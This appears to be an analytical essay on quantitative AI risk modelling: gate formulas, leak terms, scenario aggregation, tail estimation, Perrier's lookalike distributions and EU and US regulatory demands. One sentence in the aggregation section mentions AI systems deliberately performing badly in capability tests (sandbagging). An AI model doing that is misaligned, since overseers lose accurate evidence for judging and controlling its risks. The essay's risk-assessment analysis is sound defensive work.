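- A CHOICE gate applies when either part is enough but the attacker can try only one. The chance of success is 30%.

Murray and colleagues give formulas for the AND and OR gates but describe the CHOICE gate only in words. The natural formula for it is a mixture:

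chance of success = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …

Here c₁ is the probability that the attacker chooses the first route, and p₁ is that route's chance of success. The attacker chooses exactly one route, so the probabilities of the choices add up to 100% and work like scenario weights. If one route succeeds 30% of the time and the other 10%, an attacker who always picks the better route succeeds 30% of the time, and one who picks at random succeeds 20%. An OR gate would give 37%.

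An analyst who uses an OR gate for exclusive routes therefore overstates the risk. The next table shows by how much when all the routes are equally likely to succeed.

| Number of routes | 30% each, one tried | 30% each, all tried | 0.1% each, one tried | 0.1% each, all tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

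The error is proportionally larger for unlikely routes. With ten routes, using the wrong gate roughly triples the estimate if each route has a 30% chance, but multiplies it by almost ten if each has a 0.1% chance.

The OR formula also assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful if the same defences block both. Suppose half of all targets are weak, so that each route works 50% of the time, and half are strong, so that each works 10% of the time. Each route still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one works is 47%, not 51%. For steps that must all succeed, assuming independence instead underestimates the chance of success, and the error can be proportionally much larger. With five required steps, independence gives a 0.24% chance of success, while the correct figure for this mix of targets is 1.6%. The method can avoid this error because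 experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one has succeeded, but they need to take into account that an attacker who has completed the earlier steps is probably facing a weak target.

#### Routes missing from the model

Leaving routes out of a model lowers its estimate. The usual remedy is a leak term, the probability of success by a route not in the model. It serves the same purpose as a catch-all scenario. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, while accepting that their models do not include every route.

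Omitting routes from the model matters most when analysts use it to evaluate safeguards. Suppose unlisted routes have a 10% chance of success, and new safeguards reduce the chance of success for each of two listed routes from 30% to 1%.

| | Listed routes only | With unlisted routes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguards | 51% | 56% |
| After the safeguards | 2% | 12% |

The safeguards reduce the probability of success by a factor of less than 5, rather than the 26 calculated from the model, because they don't affect the routes the model doesn't list.

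Dividing a step into more detailed parts can make this problem worse. Experts who estimate only two named routes cannot allow for methods that nobody has listed, as they could if they estimated the chance of completing the step by any means. Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step when they think that choosing specific routes would introduce more error than a single overall judgement.

### Representative scenarios and total risk

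The nine cyber scenarios are compatible, since attacks of all nine kinds can happen in the same year, so their expected losses can be added without weights, like those from hurricanes and earthquakes. But the sum is not the total expected loss from AI-assisted cybercrime, because the analysts chose the scenarios as examples and did not divide the whole range of attacks among them.

The scenarios can also overlap. One covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them. Most of the damage comes when buyers use the passwords, but the analysts count only the damage from ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Another scenario covers data theft with purchased passwords. If the analysts extended the first scenario to include data theft, they would count those losses twice.

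To scale a scenario up to a category total, an analyst needs to know the scenario's share of the category's losses and whether AI would have the same proportional effect on the other losses. Suppose a scenario accounts for $2 billion of a category's $20 billion in annual losses, and AI would raise the scenario's losses by 50%. Applying 50% to the whole category gives an increase of $10 billion. If AI would raise the other losses by only 10%, the correct increase is $2.8 billion. Such an overestimate is quite likely, because the analysts selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. But they also favoured familiar attacks, so new kinds of attack could make the scaled total too low.

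Percentiles of the total are even harder to estimate, because all nine scenarios depend on the same AI capabilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that developers have underestimated those capabilities, and each scenario has an expected loss of 10 if they have and 1 if they have measured them correctly. The same error would affect all nine scenarios, so there is a 5% chance that the total is 90 instead of 9. An analyst who treated the nine errors as independent would get the same average total, about 13, but would put the chance of a total above 40 at only 0.06%. Murray and colleagues expect that failures to measure an AI's full capabilities, including cases where the AI deliberately performs badly in tests, would cause underestimates in every scenario at once.

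Murray and colleagues also suggest using a set of representative scenarios to check whether an AI system stays within a limit on total risk. Analysts would determine how each scenario relates to its wider category, then convert the overall limit into a limit for the scenario. They do not explain how to establish that relationship, which is the hardest part. They concede that decision makers would ideally have a figure for total risk, but say they gave up breadth because experts could make credible estimates only for detailed scenarios.

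### Results for cyberattacks

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues compare three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks they used. The expected loss was higher with the 2025 systems than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates for the hypothetical AI were significantly higher than those for the 2025 systems.

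The expected loss fell with the 2025 systems in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was a judgement that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. Another was the way the method turns ranges into averages. For factors other than probabilities, it calculates the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the range without AI is 2 to 100 and the most likely value is 10, the mean is 23.7. If the range with AI is 6 to 20 and the most likely value is 12, the mean is 12.3. The most likely value rises by a fifth, but the mean falls by almost half because the range no longer includes very high values. Murray and colleagues found that some estimates with AI had much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the corresponding estimates without it, so part of the reported fall is probably an artefact.

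Those estimates came from a language model. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles and treated its answers as those of five experts. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. An estimate that is 70% too low for each of attackers, attempts and damage gives a product that is 97% too low. It is therefore not surprising that the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

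Murray and colleagues report intervals that contain the middle half of the simulated results, and such intervals show very little about the tail. For the human experts, the mean lies above this interval because a minority of very high results pull it up. In the running example, the expected loss of $7.3 billion is likewise above the 75th percentile of $4.1 billion.

The human experts' distributions also became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI capability rose. The simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern, so the eight scenarios that rely on them probably understate the uncertainty about more advanced AI. Other assumptions exaggerate the risk, because the models give attackers unrestricted access to AI and do not allow for better defences. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which is sensible because one choice of estimator can change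 the result tenfold.

### Why the method misses the tail

Each run of the simulation produces an expected annual loss, not the loss in a particular year. The spread of the results therefore measures how unsure the experts are about the expected loss. Suppose they all know that a disaster costing $100 billion has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Every run then gives an expected loss of $1 billion, so the results have no spread. The simulation would put the chance of an annual loss above $50 billion at zero, when it is actually 1%.

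Murray and colleagues give two examples of claims their method could support: a stated probability that annual cyber damage will exceed some amount, and 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The simulation supports only the claim about expected damage. In the running example, it would reduce each scenario to its mean loss, which would put the chance of a loss above $100 billion at zero instead of 1.25%.

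Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably understates total risk when losses are fat-tailed, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. Expected loss includes rare disasters in principle, but people find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average. For a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, the mean is 4.5 times the most likely value, so an expert who thinks of a typical attack when asked for the average damage will give much too low a figure. The fitted distributions also have upper limits, so they assign no probability to larger losses.

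A two-level simulation would solve part of the problem. Its outer loop would draw the uncertain factors, as the present method does, and its inner loop would simulate individual years with them. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension, but it would require a distribution of damage from individual attacks, including the rare, very costly ones, and there is little data for that.

### Borrowed distributions for AI failures

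Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing the missing distributions from similar processes with better records. Perrier calls these lookalike distributions and applies them to companies that replace parts of a workflow with AI. For example, the time that conventional machines take to collect goods in a warehouse can stand in for the time that AI-controlled robots would take. The analyst then adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure:

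F(x) = (1 − ε)F₀(x) + εF₁(x)

The model mixes two incompatible cases, the borrowed distribution F₀ and a heavy-tailed distribution for failures F₁, with weight ε on F₁, the severe case. This gives the tail its own model, as Murray and colleagues recommend, but someone still has to choose ε. Perrier relies on expert judgement at first and on data later. Because short records contain little information about rare failures, data will correct the ordinary part of the distribution long before the tail.

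Perrier tests the approach on an invented workflow in which a company forecasts demand, collects goods from a warehouse and delivers them. Two methods link the stages. A copula combines separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen degree of dependence. A Markov chain moves each stage between states such as working, minor failure and major failure, with a fixed probability for each move. In the results below, "partial AI" means AI replaces only some of the stages.

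| Method | Use of AI | Mean total | Chance of exceeding threshold | 95% VaR | ES, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula (threshold 30) | None | 13.0 | 17% | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| | Partial | 10.9 | 11% | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| | Full | 11.8 | 5% | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain (threshold 100) | None | 39.6 | 4% | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| | Partial | 40.4 | 6% | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| | Full | 43.9 | 11% | 166.6 | 210.8 |

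With the copula, full use of AI reduces VaR by 29% but raises ES by 25%. A manager who looked only at VaR or at the chance of exceeding 30 would conclude that the workflow had become safer, even though its worst outcomes had become worse.

Partial AI improves all four measures with the copula and worsens all four with the Markov chain. The two methods differ in both their inputs and how they link stages, so the opposite results do not show which difference matters more. Both results provide little evidence about real AI systems, because the extreme failures are assumptions.

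Perrier describes the AI forecaster's rare failures as large compared with its ordinary errors, but under those assumptions the failures average only about 3.7 percentage points, while the ordinary errors average about 8 in absolute size. The heavier tail in the copula results presumably comes from the other two stages. Analysts can catch this kind of mistake by comparing F₁ with F₀ before running a simulation.

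Perrier's mixture would complement SaferAI's method. Suppose the four factors give an expected loss of $100 million from ordinary attacks, and analysts add a 1% yearly chance of an attack costing $50 billion. The expected loss rises to $600 million, most of which depends on the 1% and $50 billion estimates. Benchmarks provide little evidence for either estimate, so the analysts should report them separately.

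### What regulators ask for and what developers do

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks providers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that there is no consensus on what they are. They add that California's SB 53 and AI developers' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave the methods largely open.

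General standards do not settle the matter either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they accept qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures of risk, depending on the purpose. Without a clearer definition of risk modelling, a developer could claim to have modelled the risk either by describing each scenario in words or by calculating a loss distribution for each, but only the loss distributions could be used to calculate a combined tail.

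Semi-quantitative methods place each scenario in a band for likelihood and another for severity. Murray and colleagues describe one such method for AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which the bands cover orders of magnitude. Bands suit experts who cannot defend an exact figure, but the uncertainties in likelihood and severity multiply. A scenario with a likelihood between 0.1% and 1% and a loss between $1 billion and $10 billion has an expected loss between $1 million and $100 million.

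Developers' safety frameworks have mostly not included such estimates. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues describe the typical approach as a set of if-then rules: a developer applies certain safeguards if tests show that an AI has a dangerous capability. Touzet and colleagues found that most published risk estimates measured only what AI models can do. These rules and tests provide no probabilities or losses to combine. Both descriptions date from 2025, and developers' 2026 risk reports may go further.

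Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The US aviation regulator already sets such a limit, requiring failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. If an AI regulator copied this approach, its limit would have to cover unlisted scenarios too. Otherwise, a developer with five separate disaster scenarios, each with a yearly probability of 0.03%, would fail a limit of 0.1% if it listed all five but could pass by leaving out two.
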